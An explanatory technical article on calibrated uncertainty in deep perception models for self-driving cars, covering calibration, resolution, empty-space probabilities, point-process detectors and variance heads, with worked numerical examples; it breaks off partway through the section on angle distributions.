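# Uncertainty in deep perception models: calibrated probabilities and point estimates with reliability data

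## What a perception system reports, and what calibration means

A deep perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a statement about the world state, meaning the facts that the rest of the system needs. These facts might include whether a pedestrian is ahead of a car or how far a plane is from the centre line of a runway. The data may be camera images, medical scans or the returns of a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Mathematically, the model is a function that maps an input $x$ to an answer about the world state $y$. Engineers train the model by adjusting its very large number of weights until its outputs fit a collection of examples whose true answers people have recorded.

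Every perception model makes mistakes, so any system that acts on its output needs an estimate of how reliable that output is. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argued in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that if a car's detection network cannot confidently determine whether an obstruction is ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. The number used to make that decision can come from the model itself, for each image, or from tests that engineers ran beforehand.

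### Two outputs for the same road

Suppose a driving system must determine whether a pedestrian is ahead. A probabilistic detector outputs "70% pedestrian" for the current camera image. This is a per-image probability, computed afresh for each input. A yes/no detector given the same image outputs "no pedestrian". This is a point estimate, a single best answer with no statement of how likely it is to be wrong. Before release, however, its developers tested it on a large collection of labelled images and found that it missed 4% of the pedestrians in them. The 4% is a reliability figure, an error rate for a point estimate, averaged over labelled test data.

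In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) write the point estimate as $\hat{y} = f(x, W)$, where $W$ is the weights, and the probabilistic output as a distribution $p(y \mid x, D)$, where $D$ is the training data. The same hardware and most of the same network can produce either output. Many yes/no detectors compute a score internally and discard it after comparing it with a threshold.

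The 70% is conditional on this image, and a clearer image would have produced a different number. The 4% is conditional on all the test images that contained a pedestrian, so it stays the same whether the current image shows a bright crossing at noon or a nearly black lane. Suppose that four fifths of those test images were taken in daylight, where the detector missed 1% of pedestrians, and one fifth at night, where it missed 16%. The overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4%, which is too high for daylight and too low for night.

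The 4% is the share of real pedestrians that the detector misses, which differs from the chance that a pedestrian is present when the detector reports none. Computing that chance requires further counts from the test, which engineers usually set out in a confusion matrix, a table of true states against reported states.

### Calibration

A reported 70% is useful only if it means what it appears to mean. For a yes-or-no event, let $Y$ be 1 if a pedestrian is ahead and 0 if not, and let $h(X)$ be the probability that the model reports for input $X$. The model is calibrated if

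$$P(Y = 1 \mid h(X) = q) = q \quad \text{for every value } q \text{ that it reports.}$$

A perception system is calibrated if 70% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 contain a pedestrian, and likewise for every other value. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, explain the definition with a weather forecast. We can't tell whether 0.7 was the right probability of rain for a single day, because that day is either wet or dry, but we can collect the days with a forecast of 0.7 and count how many were wet.

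The model computes the 70% from a single image, but calibration only guarantees how often pedestrians appear across all the images given that score. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one calibrated forecaster can give a day a 60% chance of rain while another gives the same day 30%. The forecasts do not contradict each other, because each forecaster groups that day with a different set of days. Calibration across a whole group can also hide errors within parts of it. Suppose that four fifths of the images scored 0.7 were taken by day and 75% of those contain a pedestrian, while one fifth were taken at night and only 50% of those do. Then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%, so the detector is calibrated at that score even though the score is 5 percentage points too low by day and 20 too high at night. Gopalan and Hu give a medical example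 in which a risk score is calibrated for the whole population but miscalibrated for a small group of patients with a certain history.

Calibration is still useful because it lets a user take the reported probability at face value. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9, so carrying it minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Someone who knows only a calibrated forecast should apply that same threshold to the forecast, even if a better forecaster exists.

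A classifier that chooses among several classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and empty road, usually reports its top label $\hat{Y}$ together with a confidence $\hat{P}$. Guo and colleagues call it perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p,$$

so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. Most later work calls this condition confidence calibration. It is weaker than it looks, because it pools all the labels. Gupta and Ramdas construct a case that carries over directly to the road. A classifier reports "pedestrian" with confidence 0.6 on half its images and is right on 20% of them; on the other half it reports "cyclist" with confidence 0.6 and is always right. The average accuracy is 60%, the condition holds, and the 0.6 is badly wrong for either label. They found a milder version of the pattern in a real network,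 a ResNet-50 that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545, yet accuracy was about 0.2 when the network had chosen one particular class and about 0.9 when it had chosen another.

Their remedy is to condition on everything that the user receives, the label as well as the confidence:

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p, \hat{Y} = l) = p \quad \text{for every label } l \text{ and confidence } p.$$

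They call this top-label calibration, but Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, found that other authors use the name for the weaker, pooled condition. A still stronger requirement is that the whole list of class probabilities match the observed frequencies, but Gupta and Ramdas consider this infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes. Resin and colleagues show that most of these distinctions disappear for a single yes-or-no event, which is one reason the pedestrian question is a convenient running example.

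### Resolution

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless. Suppose that 10% of all images contain a pedestrian, and a forecaster reports "10%" for every image without processing any of them. It is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the images that receive this forecast contain a pedestrian. But a car would receive the same number on an empty motorway and outside a school. Building such a forecaster takes very little data. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) bounds the expected squared calibration error of a constant forecast, set to the average of $N$ labels, by $1/(4N)$. With 1,000 labels the bound is 0.00025, which corresponds to a typical gap of at most 1.6 percentage points between the forecast and the true frequency.

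What the constant forecaster lacks is resolution, the extent to which the stated probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. A standard measure of forecast quality, the Brier score, shows how resolution and calibration fit together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Write $\bar{y}$ for the base rate and $C$ for the observed frequency among inputs that share a score. Then

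$$\text{Brier score} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) \; - \; E[(C-\bar{y})^2] \; + \; E[(h-C)^2].$$

The term $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ depends only on how common pedestrians are. The term with the minus sign is the resolution, and the last term penalizes miscalibration.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 100 contain a pedestrian. A forecaster that gives every image a 10% probability is calibrated but has no resolution, and its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A detector gives 70% to 100 images, of which 70 contain a pedestrian, and 3.3% to the other 900, of which 30 do. Its resolution is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.033 − 0.1)² = 0.04, which lowers its score to 0.05. The miscalibration penalty is zero for both, so checking calibration alone would not distinguish them.

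Lost resolution is also harder to restore than lost calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 50% for two equally common kinds of input, one with a 90% chance of the event and one with a 10% chance. The model is calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25 where 0.09 was attainable. No later correction can recover the 0.16 difference, because a correction uses only the model's output, which is the same for every input. The meaning of "sharpness" also varies between papers. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the resolution term, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for how concentrated the predicted distribution is.

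### Softmax scores

Most classifiers already output numbers that look like probabilities. The last layer of the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With logits of 2.0 for pedestrian, 0.7 for cyclist and 0.2 for empty road, softmax gives 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11. Doubling all three logits gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The top label is the same in both cases, so accuracy cannot show which set of numbers is right. A network with random weights would also produce three positive numbers that sum to 1.

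Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood rather than optimising accuracy directly. For each training image, this loss is $-\log$ of the probability that the network gave to the true class. With unlimited data, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so training ought to favour calibrated probabilities. But a real training set is finite, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of it correctly. After that, Guo and colleagues explain, the loss falls further only if the network becomes more confident. Raising the probability from 0.70 to 0.91 for a correctly classified pedestrian cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.09. The high confidence is justified on the training images, because the network classifies almost all of them correctly, but it stays high on new images, where the network is right less often. Guo and colleagues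 observed this in a 110-layer network on a benchmark of 100 image classes. Late in training, its log-likelihood on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Berta and colleagues likewise found that calibration error and the ability to separate classes reach their best values at different points in training.

Softmax scores can be too high or too low. For some years, studies usually found overconfidence, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) still reported slight overconfidence in most models on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a later generation of image models and found that their confidence on familiar data was too low. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer but worse calibrated. It classified 86.2% of images correctly with an expected calibration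 error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Engineers can't infer the size or direction of the error from an architecture's reputation, so they have to measure it for the model they intend to use.

### Fog and unfamiliar objects

A detector's uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. In thick fog, for example, a pedestrian and a signpost may leave the same grey smear on the image. If half of all such smears are pedestrians, the correct probability of a pedestrian is 50%, and a million more foggy training images would not change it. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists sun glare and raindrops as other causes, and Feng and colleagues add night-time camera images and distant objects that return only a few lidar points.

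Uncertainty can also arise in clear air, when the object is unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues mention the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities and very rare in Western Europe. A network trained on European streets has little basis for classifying one, even in a sharp image. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge, and training on labelled pictures of tricycles would reduce it. You cannot tell from a single softmax score which kind of uncertainty is present. The score for the tricycle may not even be low, since training did not constrain the network's output for such objects.

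According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the US road-safety regulator is examining nine crashes involving Tesla's camera-based driving system, including one that killed a pedestrian. In the crashes it reviewed, the regulator found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired camera visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact.

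The division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is convenient but not firm. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. In the fog example, adding a radar would remove much of the "irreducible" uncertainty about the grey smear. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of data from the distribution the system meets in use, yet disappears after one observation of a different kind. A rough analogy is a fleet that records only on streets without tricycles and learns nothing about tricycles however long it drives. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*,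 add that researchers use each term for several distinct mathematical quantities. The terms are still useful for asking whether a better sensor or different training data would help, but a software output labelled "epistemic" needs a definition before anyone relies on it.

### Data sets and distribution shift

Engineers divide their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights and the calibration set to adjust the probabilities or set error bounds. They use the test set only for the final measurements, including reliability figures such as the 4%. They keep the sets separate because a network is usually more accurate on images it has trained on. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that fitting a correction on the training data can make calibration look better than it is.

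Keeping the sets apart does not help if all of them differ from the data the system receives on the road. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Guo and colleagues assume no shift when they describe their corrections, and both kinds of output depend on that assumption. Suppose that in winter half of the images with a pedestrian are night images, up from one fifth in the test. The yes/no detector still misses 1% by day and 16% by night, but its overall miss rate rises to 8.5%, more than double the published figure. If night images also grow to half of those that the probabilistic detector scores at 0.7, only 62.5% of that group contain a pedestrian. Separate figures for day and night would still be accurate after this change, because only the proportion of night images changed. They would not be reliable in snow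 if none of the three sets contained it.

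## Deciding what the probabilities should cover: labels, positions and empty space

A probability distribution covers only the world states that its designers chose to include. The pedestrian detector in the previous section had two states, a pedestrian ahead or none, so its 70% probability didn't help decide whether to steer left or right. Before engineers pick a network or training method, they have to decide which facts the probabilities will cover. That choice limits what the planner, the software that selects a path and speed, can compute.

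### Class labels and boxes

The simplest choice is to assign probabilities to a list of classes. For an image or a patch of one, the network outputs something like 70% pedestrian, 19% cyclist and 11% empty road. A planner can use these numbers to estimate how fast the thing ahead might move, but not to get its position, its distance or a count of objects.

Object detectors predict a box around each object as well as a label, and the probabilistic detectors that Feng and colleagues review attach a distribution to both. The detector used in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the four coordinates that define a box in a camera image a normal distribution with its own variance. The detector in *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) works in three dimensions. It predicts a centre, a size and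 a heading for each object, with a variance for every position and size value and an equivalent measure of spread for the heading. It also predicts a velocity, but without an uncertainty estimate.

A planner can use these variances to compute clearances. Suppose the detector places the rear of a parked van 20 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the error is normally distributed, the chance that the rear is closer than 19 m, which is two standard deviations below the estimate, is about 2.3%. That figure depends on the variance being accurate, and Ries and colleagues warn that the raw variances from such networks are typically miscalibrated.

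Separate variances also omit correlations between coordinates. Most of the detectors in Feng and colleagues' review treat the coordinates as independent, an assumption that works worst when the object is partly hidden. If the van's left and right edges each have a standard deviation of 0.3 m and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel at the centre, which has a standard deviation of 0.21 m, while the width has one of 0.42 m. If instead the whole box is shifted sideways, both edges are wrong by the same amount, so the width is exact and the centre has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The detector reports the same two edge variances in both cases.

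### Objects that the detector missed

A box distribution describes an object the detector has already found. An ordinary detector outputs a list of objects with a score for each, but no score for the rest of the image. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, attribute this to training, in which detectors learn to treat every unlabelled area as background. A planner that treats an area as safe to drive because no object was reported there is relying on a probability of empty space that the detector doesn't compute.

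The usual calibration measures also leave out missed objects. Beemelmanns and colleagues compare the confidence of the reported detections with the share of them that lie within 2 m of a real object, and they check the box variances only on detections that pass this test. If a detector reports 50 boxes at 90% confidence in scenes with 100 pedestrians, and 45 of the boxes are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated even though it missed 55 pedestrians.

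Missed objects cause some collisions, but not most. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorted the collisions of driving systems that learn to plan directly from sensor data. Between 10.6% and 20.7% involved an object that the system had not detected, and 71% to 85% involved one that it had. The study counted only detections with a score of at least 0.2, so the system may have responded weakly to some of the "undetected" objects. Several of the methods below try to use such weak responses.

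### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid assigns probabilities to places instead of objects. It divides the space around the vehicle into cells, and the network outputs the probability that something occupies each one. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 200 × 200 × 16 cells, each 0.5 m on a side, which covers a block 100 m square and 8 m high. From six camera images, its network assigns each of the 640,000 cells to one of 17 classes, including "unoccupied", and gives an uncertainty for each assignment.

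A planner can look up any spot in the grid, whether or not a detector reported an object there. But the grid does not show which cells belong to the same object. A row of occupied cells could be one bus or several pedestrians, which would move quite differently. *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View* (Kängsepp and Kull, 2022) concludes that a planner should have both a grid and a list of objects.

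Another weakness of grids is that the collision probability calculated for a path can depend on the size of the cells. Laconte, Kasmi and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments*, give the example of a robot crossing ground where every cell has a 10% chance of being occupied. If the path crosses two cells, multiplying their chances of being empty gives a collision probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With cells half as wide, the same path over the same ground crosses four, and the result is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. The calculation treats the cells as independent, but one obstacle often fills several neighbouring cells. Some planners avoid the multiplication by taking the highest probability along the path, but then ten risky cells count the same as one.

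Laconte and colleagues replace the probability per cell with a density $\lambda$, the expected number of collisions per square metre. A very small piece of the path, with area $\Delta a$, then has a collision probability of $\lambda \, \Delta a$. Multiplying the chances of getting safely through all the pieces, and letting the pieces shrink, gives

$$P(\text{collision on path } \mathcal{P}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{\mathcal{P}} \lambda(x)\, dx\right).$$

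A vehicle that sweeps 4 m² at a density of 0.05 per square metre has a collision probability of $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or 18%. The number of cells the 4 m² is divided into doesn't change this probability, because the exponents add up to the same total. *SAFARI* (2026) uses this kind of map for autonomous inspection and fills it in by counting the sensor beams that passed through each cell and the beams that hit something.

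### Distributions over whole sets of objects

Some questions concern the whole scene, such as how many pedestrians are on a crossing and whether the detector has found them all. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (Hess, Petersson and Svensson, 2022) answers them with a single distribution over the complete set of objects in the image. Each detection becomes a potential object that exists with probability $r$ and, if it exists, has its own distribution over labels and boxes.

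A distribution built only from detections cannot contain more objects than the detector reported. If the scene holds three people and the detector found two, the distribution gives the true set of objects zero probability. Hess and colleagues therefore borrow a component from tracking theory to represent undetected objects. Williams (2012) used it in *Hybrid Poisson and multi-Bernoulli filters* for targets that a tracker has never detected. The number of undetected objects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting events that occur independently at some average rate. Hess and colleagues remove all predictions with $r$ below 0.1 from the list of detections and use the sum of their probabilities as that rate.

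Suppose a detector reports two pedestrians, with $r = 0.9$ and $r = 0.6$, and also makes ten low-probability predictions of 0.005 each. The expected number of undetected pedestrians is 0.05. The probability that the scene is empty is 0.1 × 0.4 × $e^{-0.05}$ = 3.8%. The probability that it contains no one beyond the two reported is $e^{-0.05}$ = 95%, which an ordinary list of boxes could not provide.

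Hess and colleagues tested the idea on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, by measuring how much probability each detector gave to the true set of objects. A version of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, did best after they trained it directly on this measure. But it also had the lowest mean average precision (mAP) of the nine they compared, at 0.326. mAP is the standard accuracy score for detectors and rewards finding objects and placing their boxes well. This version of Faster R-CNN left many objects to the Poisson component, which described them reasonably well. However, that component consists of the detector's own faint predictions, so an object that produced no response adds nothing to it. A good score on whole photographs also does not show whether a figure such as 95% would be calibrated for a particular stretch of road.

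### A probability for the road ahead

Kängsepp and Kull propose making that figure a standard output. In their scheme, a perception system reports the probability that each detected object exists, along with distributions over its location, shape and future path. It also reports the probability that an undetected object is present in each of several regions, such as the car's own lane at various distances. Existence probabilities matter when no path avoids every reported object and the planner has to choose a path through the object most likely to be a false alarm. The probabilities for regions mainly affect speed. In fog, a car may need to slow down even though its detector has reported nothing.

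They tested the proposal on FIERY, a network that turns six camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above, with an occupancy probability for each 0.5 m × 0.5 m cell. They trained it to find pedestrians because it found vehicles so reliably that a test set of limited size would reveal little about its errors. To get the probability for a region, they removed the cells of detected pedestrians and added up the remaining probabilities. When the probabilities are tiny, this sum is close to the result of multiplying together each cell's probability of being empty and subtracting the product from 1. They then divided the sum by five, because a typical pedestrian covers five cells. A 10 m × 20 m area has 800 cells, so if each had a probability of 0.0001, the result would be 0.08 / 5 = 1.6%.

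For an area of that size in front of the car, the raw probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011, and most of them were too low. Kängsepp and Kull then calibrated every cell separately. The error measured on cells fell from 0.00035 to 0.000013, but the error for the area rose to 0.069. Only calibrating the area's probability directly reduced this error, to 0.003. A planner that uses probabilities for regions therefore needs them calibrated on regions, even if the cell probabilities are already well calibrated.

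The 0.003 is weaker evidence than it looks because only 30 undetected pedestrians appeared in that area across 4,096 test frames. A system that always reported zero would have had an error of at most 30/4,096, or about 0.007, which is lower than FIERY's raw figure. Kängsepp and Kull say firmer results need more data. They also found the probabilities too high for safe driving, because the network spread its pedestrian predictions over too large an area.

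### A point process over the image

Riedlinger and colleagues make empty space part of the training itself. They treat the labels of an image as a scatter of points, one at the centre of each object's box. Each point carries a "mark" that records the width, height and class of the object. A marked point process is a probability distribution over such scatters, and theirs is of the Poisson type. For every pixel position $\xi$ the network outputs an intensity $\lambda(\xi)$, and the sum of the intensity over a region $A$ is the expected number of object centres there:

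$$\Lambda(A) = \int_A \lambda(\xi)\, d\xi, \qquad P(n \text{ centres in } A) = \frac{\Lambda(A)^n}{n!}\, e^{-\Lambda(A)}.$$

Setting $n = 0$ gives $\exp(-\Lambda(A))$, the probability that the region contains no object centre. Laconte and colleagues use the same formula for collisions, but here a neural network supplies the density.

The image has a total area of 1, so each pixel in an image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels has an area of 1/2,097,152. For a test box of 1,000 pixels on a clear stretch of road where the intensity averages 100, $\Lambda(A)$ = 100 × 1,000 / 2,097,152 = 0.048, and the probability that the box contains no centres is $e^{-0.048}$ = 95%. For a box of the same size around a half-hidden figure where the intensity averages 2,000, $\Lambda(A)$ is 0.95 and the probability drops to 39%.

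For an image with labelled centres $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the part of the training loss that shapes the intensity is

$$\int \lambda(\xi)\, d\xi - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \lambda(\xi_i).$$

The integral penalises intensity everywhere, including on empty road, and the sum rewards it at the true centres. Other terms train the predicted sizes and classes. To produce an ordinary list of boxes, the method computes the expected number of objects in the image and takes that many peaks of the intensity.

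The Poisson form overestimates the chance that a region is empty when the region certainly contains exactly one object. The loss is then lowest at $\Lambda(A) = 1$, which gives a probability of $e^{-1}$ ≈ 37% that the region is empty. The potential objects of Hess and colleagues do not have this problem, since $r = 0.99$ leaves a 1% chance that there is no object. Riedlinger and colleagues found some miscalibration at intermediate probabilities, and suspect that the network uses part of its capacity to fit the chances of one, two or more objects. Overestimating the chance of empty space matters less if the planner also avoids the objects in the list of boxes.

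### Counting the size of objects

A region can be free of object centres and still be blocked. The rear third of a bus contains no centre, because the centre lies in the middle of the bus. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore define a stricter sense of "free", in which no object's box touches the region. Its probability is

$$P(\text{no box touches } A) = \exp\left(-\int \lambda(\xi)\, P(\text{a box centred at } \xi \text{ touches } A)\, d\xi\right),$$

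where the integral runs over the whole image, since a large object can reach $A$ from some distance away.

For a rectangular region, the probability inside the integral is easy to compute. A box touches the region if the horizontal distance between their centres is at most half the sum of their widths, and the same holds vertically for their heights. Suppose the test region is 40 pixels wide and has no intensity itself, but a faint peak with a total intensity of 0.05 lies level with it, 100 pixels to the left of its centre. An object at the peak reaches the region if it is at least 160 pixels wide. The network predicts a width of 200 pixels, with errors that follow a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) of scale 30, so the object reaches the region with probability 87%. The integral is 0.05 × 0.87 = 0.043, which makes the region free with probability 96%, compared with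 100% under the simpler formula for centres.

### The calibration test

The main test used Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from German cities. Riedlinger and colleagues drew 50 random boxes of a fixed area in each of the 500 validation images and compared the predicted probabilities that the boxes were free with how often they were free. For comparison, they used semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and multiplied the probabilities of "road" for all the pixels in each box. They ran both approaches with three network designs. The calibration errors for boxes of 1,000 pixels were as follows.

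| Network design | Segmentation | Segmentation after Platt scaling | Point process, no centre in box | Point process, no object touching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.2245 | 0.0544 | 0.0029 | 0.0842 |
| HRNet | 0.1443 | 0.0212 | 0.0019 | 0.1050 |
| SegFormer | 0.0593 | 0.0159 | 0.0018 | 0.0737 |

Platt scaling is a standard correction that rescales and shifts a model's scores. For boxes without centres, the point process has a much lower error than even the corrected segmentation. But the two methods define an empty box differently. Segmentation counts a box as free only if every pixel is road, whereas a box without a centre may lie half on a pavement or across the side of a lorry. When the point process has to rule out any contact with an object, which is closer to what a planner needs, its error is 29 to 55 times as large. With SegFormer, it is then worse than uncorrected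 segmentation. An average gap of 7 to 11 percentage points is large for deciding whether to drive into a space, although Riedlinger and colleagues call these errors small. The figure was 0.153 on aerial drone images and 0.120 on images from a small ground robot.

They ran the same test on two ordinary detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, treating each detector's internal scores for small image patches as pixel probabilities. For boxes of 1,000 pixels, both had an error of 0.9915, which is possible only if the predicted probability of free space was close to zero in boxes that were nearly all free. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a positive constant, reduced the error to 0.5435. It could not have done much better, because it cannot move a probability from below 50% to above it. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant, reduced the error to 0.0023, as good as the point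 process, but only for boxes of the size used to fit the correction. At other sizes, the errors were about as large as without correction.

The 0.9915 also shows that a low error is easy to reach in this test. If more than 99% of the boxes are free, a constant forecast of 99% would have an error below 0.01, even though it has no resolution.

### Why multiplying pixels fails

The corrections fail at other sizes because the pixel-based methods multiply the pixels' probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose an object completely covers a 1,000-pixel region in one image out of a thousand, and the region is empty in the rest. Each pixel is free 99.9% of the time, and so is the whole region. Multiplying the 1,000 pixel probabilities, however, gives 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though each is perfectly calibrated, because the product counts the same possible object a thousand times.

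Doubling the area of a box doubles the number of factors, so the product is roughly squared. Suppose nearly all boxes of 1,000 and 2,000 pixels are free, but a box of the smaller size gets a raw probability of $e^{-10}$ and one of the larger size gets $e^{-20}$. Adding 15 to the log-odds raises the smaller box's probability to 99.3%, which is about right, but raises the larger box's to only 0.7%. Riedlinger and colleagues extend the argument to an image with ever finer pixels. In the limit, any network that is calibrated on single pixels and ever makes a mistake would give every region a zero probability of being empty.

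The point process also multiplies probabilities across regions, but it counts object centres rather than occupied pixels. The probability that two neighbouring regions both contain no centres is $e^{-\Lambda(A)} \times e^{-\Lambda(B)}$. An object covers many pixels but has only one centre, so in the example above the network can spread a total intensity of 0.001 over the region, which gives a probability of $e^{-0.001}$, or 99.9%, that it contains no centres. Using finer pixels doesn't change this result, because each pixel covers a smaller area. The method still assumes that centres occur independently, which is not quite true of solid objects because they cannot overlap, but this is a much milder assumption than independence between the pixels of a single car.

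### Accuracy, speed and scope

The point process detects objects somewhat less accurately than older detectors. On Cityscapes, its three versions reached an mAP of 49.4%, 51.0% and 55.5%, compared with 57.1% for CenterNet and 59.3% for Faster R-CNN. Riedlinger and colleagues point out that the older detectors have had several generations of tuning. Running five DeepLabv3+ networks and averaging them raised that version's mAP to 54.3% and left its calibration about the same. A single DeepLabv3+ network processes 16.2 images a second, compared with 29.4 for a Faster R-CNN of similar size. The larger HRNet version is nearly as fast as a Faster R-CNN of its size.

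"Free" also has a narrower meaning here than it would for a driver. On Cityscapes the network was trained on vehicles and people, so its intensity covers those but not, for example, a fallen branch. Its regions are also patches of the image, so a planner has to convert its intended path into image regions before it can use the probabilities. A thousand pixels may show a small piece of road near the bottom of the picture but a long stretch near the horizon. The grid in Kängsepp and Kull's test is already in metres, which makes it easier to plan with, although their evidence comes from only 30 missed pedestrians.

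## Making a deep network output a distribution

Softmax already produces a distribution over class labels, but its scores may stay high when an object is unfamiliar. For a distance, a box edge or a heading, an ordinary network outputs a single number with no indication of how far off it may be. The methods that address these problems differ in the kind of uncertainty they capture and in how many times the network has to run for each image.

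### Variance heads

A variance head is an extra output for the expected size of the network's error. For each quantity $y$, such as the distance to a van, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which together define a normal distribution:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Engineers train the network on the negative log-likelihood, as they would a classifier. Taking $-\log p(y)$ and dropping the constant $\frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$ gives the loss

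$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2.$$

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with $\sigma$, and the second penalises a large $\sigma$. Suppose that in heavy rain the distance estimates are always off by 2 m. With $\sigma$ = 1 m the loss is 4/2 + 0 = 2.00, and with $\sigma$ = 4 m it is 4/32 + 1.39 = 1.51. The loss is lowest at $\sigma$ = 2 m, the true size of the error, where it is 4/8 + 0.69 = 1.19. If the errors vary, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows that the best $\sigma^2$ is their mean square. Training therefore requires only the true distances, without labels for uncertainty.

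The idea of training a network to predict a variance $\sigma^2$ along with a mean $\mu$ dates from the 1990s. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied it to every pixel of an image. The network outputs $s = \log \sigma^2$ instead of the variance, which turns the loss into $\frac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{2}s$. This avoids dividing by zero and lets $s$ take any value. For classification, the network predicts the size of the noise, and Kendall and Gal add random noise of that size to the logits and average the softmax results over many draws.

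Dividing by $\sigma^2$ also makes the network learn less from images with a large predicted $\sigma$. An image with a predicted $\sigma$ of 4 m has one sixteenth of the weight of an image with a $\sigma$ of 1 m, so wrong labels and images that cannot be predicted well do less damage. On Make3D, a collection of outdoor photographs with laser-measured depths, the variance head cut Kendall and Gal's average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, although the root-mean-square error stayed at about 3.9. The same weighting can leave difficult but learnable cases poorly fitted.

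A variance head adds almost nothing to the running time, but the normal distribution it describes can be the wrong shape. At the edge of a lamp post, a pixel may show the post at 5 m or a wall at 15 m. A normal distribution fitted to both has its peak at 10 m, where there is nothing. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) suggests a mixture of distributions or a single distribution with heavier tails for such cases.

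The more serious weakness is that $\sigma$ is unreliable on unfamiliar input. The network learns $\sigma$ from its errors on the training images, and nothing in the loss determines $\sigma$ for images unlike them. When Kendall and Gal tested a network trained on Make3D on indoor scenes from another dataset, NYUv2, the average predicted variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461.

### Angles

The normal distribution does not work well for headings, because angles wrap around. If a car's true heading is 359° and the network outputs 1°, the error is 2°, but the squared term treats it as 358°. The usual replacement is the von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped curve on a circle:

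$$p(\theta) = \frac{e^{\kappa \cos(\theta - \mu)}}{2\pi I_0(\kappa)}, \qquad L = \log I_0(\kappa) - \kappa \cos(\theta - \mu).$$

The network outputs $\mu$ and the concentration $\kappa$. $I_0$, the modified Bessel function of order zero, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A $\kappa$ of 0 spreads the probability evenly around the circle. When $\kappa$ is large, the distribution is close to a normal distribution with a variance of $1/\kappa$ in squared radians.

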